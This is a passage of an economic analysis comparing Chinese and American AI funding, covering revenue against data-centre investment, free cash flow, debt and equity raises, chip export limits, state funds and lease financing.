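The nearest American equivalent is the ratio of OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion in annual recurring revenue to Rhodium's estimate of about $800 billion for US data-centre investment in 2026.

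| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ARR in Rhodium's comparison | $10.7 billion | $105 billion |
| Investment in 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
| ARR ÷ investment | 7.7% | 13% |
| Estimated gross profit ÷ investment | 2.1% | 7% |

Chinese companies earn about a tenth as much revenue as American ones and spend about a sixth as much, so the share of spending covered by revenue is a little more than half the American level. This gap is much smaller than the one in revenue, but it widens when coverage is measured with gross profit instead.

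The American figure has at least as many faults as the Chinese one. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so the calculation compares their revenue with what their suppliers spend on building. Anthropic had non-cancellable contracts for about $269 billion of computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, equal to about four years of its revenue at July's pace. The $800 billion includes data centres that Google and Meta build for their own products, whose revenue isn't in the $105 billion. It may also include ordinary cloud computing, while Rhodium's Chinese figure is for AI infrastructure. These faults make small differences between the two percentages meaningless, but both are low enough to show that model sales cover only a small part of infrastructure spending in either country.

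### Who pays for the rest

Large internet companies can use profits from their other businesses to fund AI spending, but those profits were shrinking in both countries. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan (about -$2.4 billion) in the first half of 2026. At Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. Comparing a full year with half a year exaggerates the drop, but even half of each 2025 figure is far above the 2026 figure.

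The Chinese companies' free cash flow is low partly because Tencent made about 51 billion yuan in AI-related advance payments in the second quarter. Without those payments, the three companies' free cash flow would have been about 35 billion yuan. The prepayments moved some of the cost of the AI build-out forward but did not reduce it.

American companies covered the gap by issuing bonds, while Chinese internet companies borrowed from banks. The five American companies raised $163 billion more in debt than they repaid in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025.

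Independent developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot rely mainly on shareholders for funding, because they have no advertising or shopping business to draw on and own few buildings or machines that a bank would accept as security. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($26.7 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, including share sales on the stock exchange. The 2026 sum is nearly seven times their combined ARR.

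Rhodium bases its argument that the Chinese labs depend on share markets mainly on this. Private funding also depends on those markets indirectly, because venture investors want to sell their shares after a listing. DeepSeek is connected to them in another way, because its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, earned its money trading Chinese shares. Wright told CNBC that China's leading labs would rely heavily on a strong stock market.

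American labs, like Chinese ones, depend on investors. Anthropic took in $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026, about four times what the four Chinese developers raised in eight months. It raised more than $80 billion in its share sale in November, according to The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). A forecast seen by the Financial Times put OpenAI's total free cash flow for 2026 to 2030 at minus $278 billion. The Chinese labs have been raising far smaller sums, and they have less revenue to fall back on if investors lose interest.

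Stan reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November 2026. Zhipu still raised about $5 billion in September, but at less than half of July's share price. DeepSeek has raised over $20 billion, including a $15 billion round backed by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), a reprint of Stan's article. The sharp fall in share prices therefore made it more expensive for Zhipu, a listed developer, to raise money, but did not prevent DeepSeek, the best-known private one, from doing so. Smaller labs may have had a harder time.

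### Is money a tighter limit than chips?

Wright told The New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than US export controls on advanced chips, the focus of most discussion of what holds back Chinese AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree, at least about the present. In a leaked transcript of a call with investors, he said the company "simply can't afford" to train the largest models.

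Liang's remark supports Wright less than it first appears to, because the chip shortage is one reason training costs so much. Liang said on the same call that DeepSeek would need four of Huawei's 950 chips to match one Nvidia GB300. Sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, were asking nearly $3 million for an Nvidia server, about eight times the US price. Large companies probably pay less, but a developer paying even twice the US price gets half as much computing for its money. Better access to chips would therefore also ease the shortage of money.

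Rhodium's account of 2025 also treats chips as the larger constraint that year. Tencent's capex fell because it could not get enough chips, not because it lacked money. Supplies improved in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced more and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. But in November the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and Tencent and Alibaba warned that this would slow their growth in AI. If the rule works, they may again have money they can't spend on chips. None of this refutes Wright's claim, which concerns the long run, but it does mean that low ARR alone can't settle whether money or chips are the more important limit.

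### Bank loans, parent companies and state funds

Chinese internet companies can borrow cheaply. The median interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, compared with an average of about 4.4% on the long-term bonds of the five large American cloud companies. On $10 billion of debt, that difference saves about $160 million a year. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks in September, nearly three times the ARR of all seven Chinese developers. Chinese companies have also barely used the bond market, so they could still issue bonds if banks became reluctant to lend. The rating agency Moody's considers their borrowing disciplined so far, according to Caixin Global (2026), with cash flow and reserves covering much of the new spending.

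Moonshot and DeepSeek don't receive loans of this kind directly, but they may still benefit by renting computing power from a company that borrowed to build it. But Alibaba and ByteDance compete with these independent developers and have little reason to pass on the savings from their cheap credit when computing power is scarce.

Parent companies' profits answer Rhodium's argument best in ByteDance's case. ByteDance made a $20 billion profit in the first half, so its ability to keep investing barely depends on its model revenue. Alibaba is in a weaker position. In the second quarter its capex rose 75% and its net profit fell 75%, and it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Rhodium also warns that online shopping and advertising depend on Chinese households, whose spending growth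 is slowing. 虎嗅网 reports that 57% of the large cloud companies' 2025 revenue was linked to domestic consumption.

*The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that state money could give China an advantage in a downturn. If demand for AI disappoints, American lenders and investors may demand immediate cuts, while Chinese state banks can refinance weak projects and officials can direct orders to domestic suppliers. China would waste more money but keep building and learning. Cytera acknowledges that local governments already have heavy debts and that this approach can keep bad projects alive. Because the argument doesn't require high ARR, it directly challenges the use of revenue to judge China's staying power.

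American finance showed signs of strain by the summer. Investors placed orders for almost $5 of bonds for every $1 that large technology companies sold in February, but less than $2 in July. In September, banks trying to resell an $18 billion loan for a data centre that Oracle rents in New Mexico could get only 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. The project faces local opposition, so that price is a poor guide to AI debt in general.

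State support has mostly gone to hardware. Government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Private investors have provided most of the money for models and applications. Tian and Wright expect this split to continue, because chips fit the government's industrial policy better than frontier labs do. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* points out that the government has used state capital this way before, for solar panels and electric vehicles. Han Lin of the consultancy the Asia Group told The New York Times that frontier technology also needs risk capital that can absorb failure, which private investors have been supplying to the labs.

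More than half of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved lease financing. Fifteen leasing firms lost money when a Sichuan company that had bought chips this way went bankrupt. Nobody knows what a used AI chip will be worth in three years, so the chips securing these debts could end up worth much less than lenders are owed. But if state investment produces enough good chips, Zhipu and DeepSeek will need less money from shareholders to do the same amount of training.
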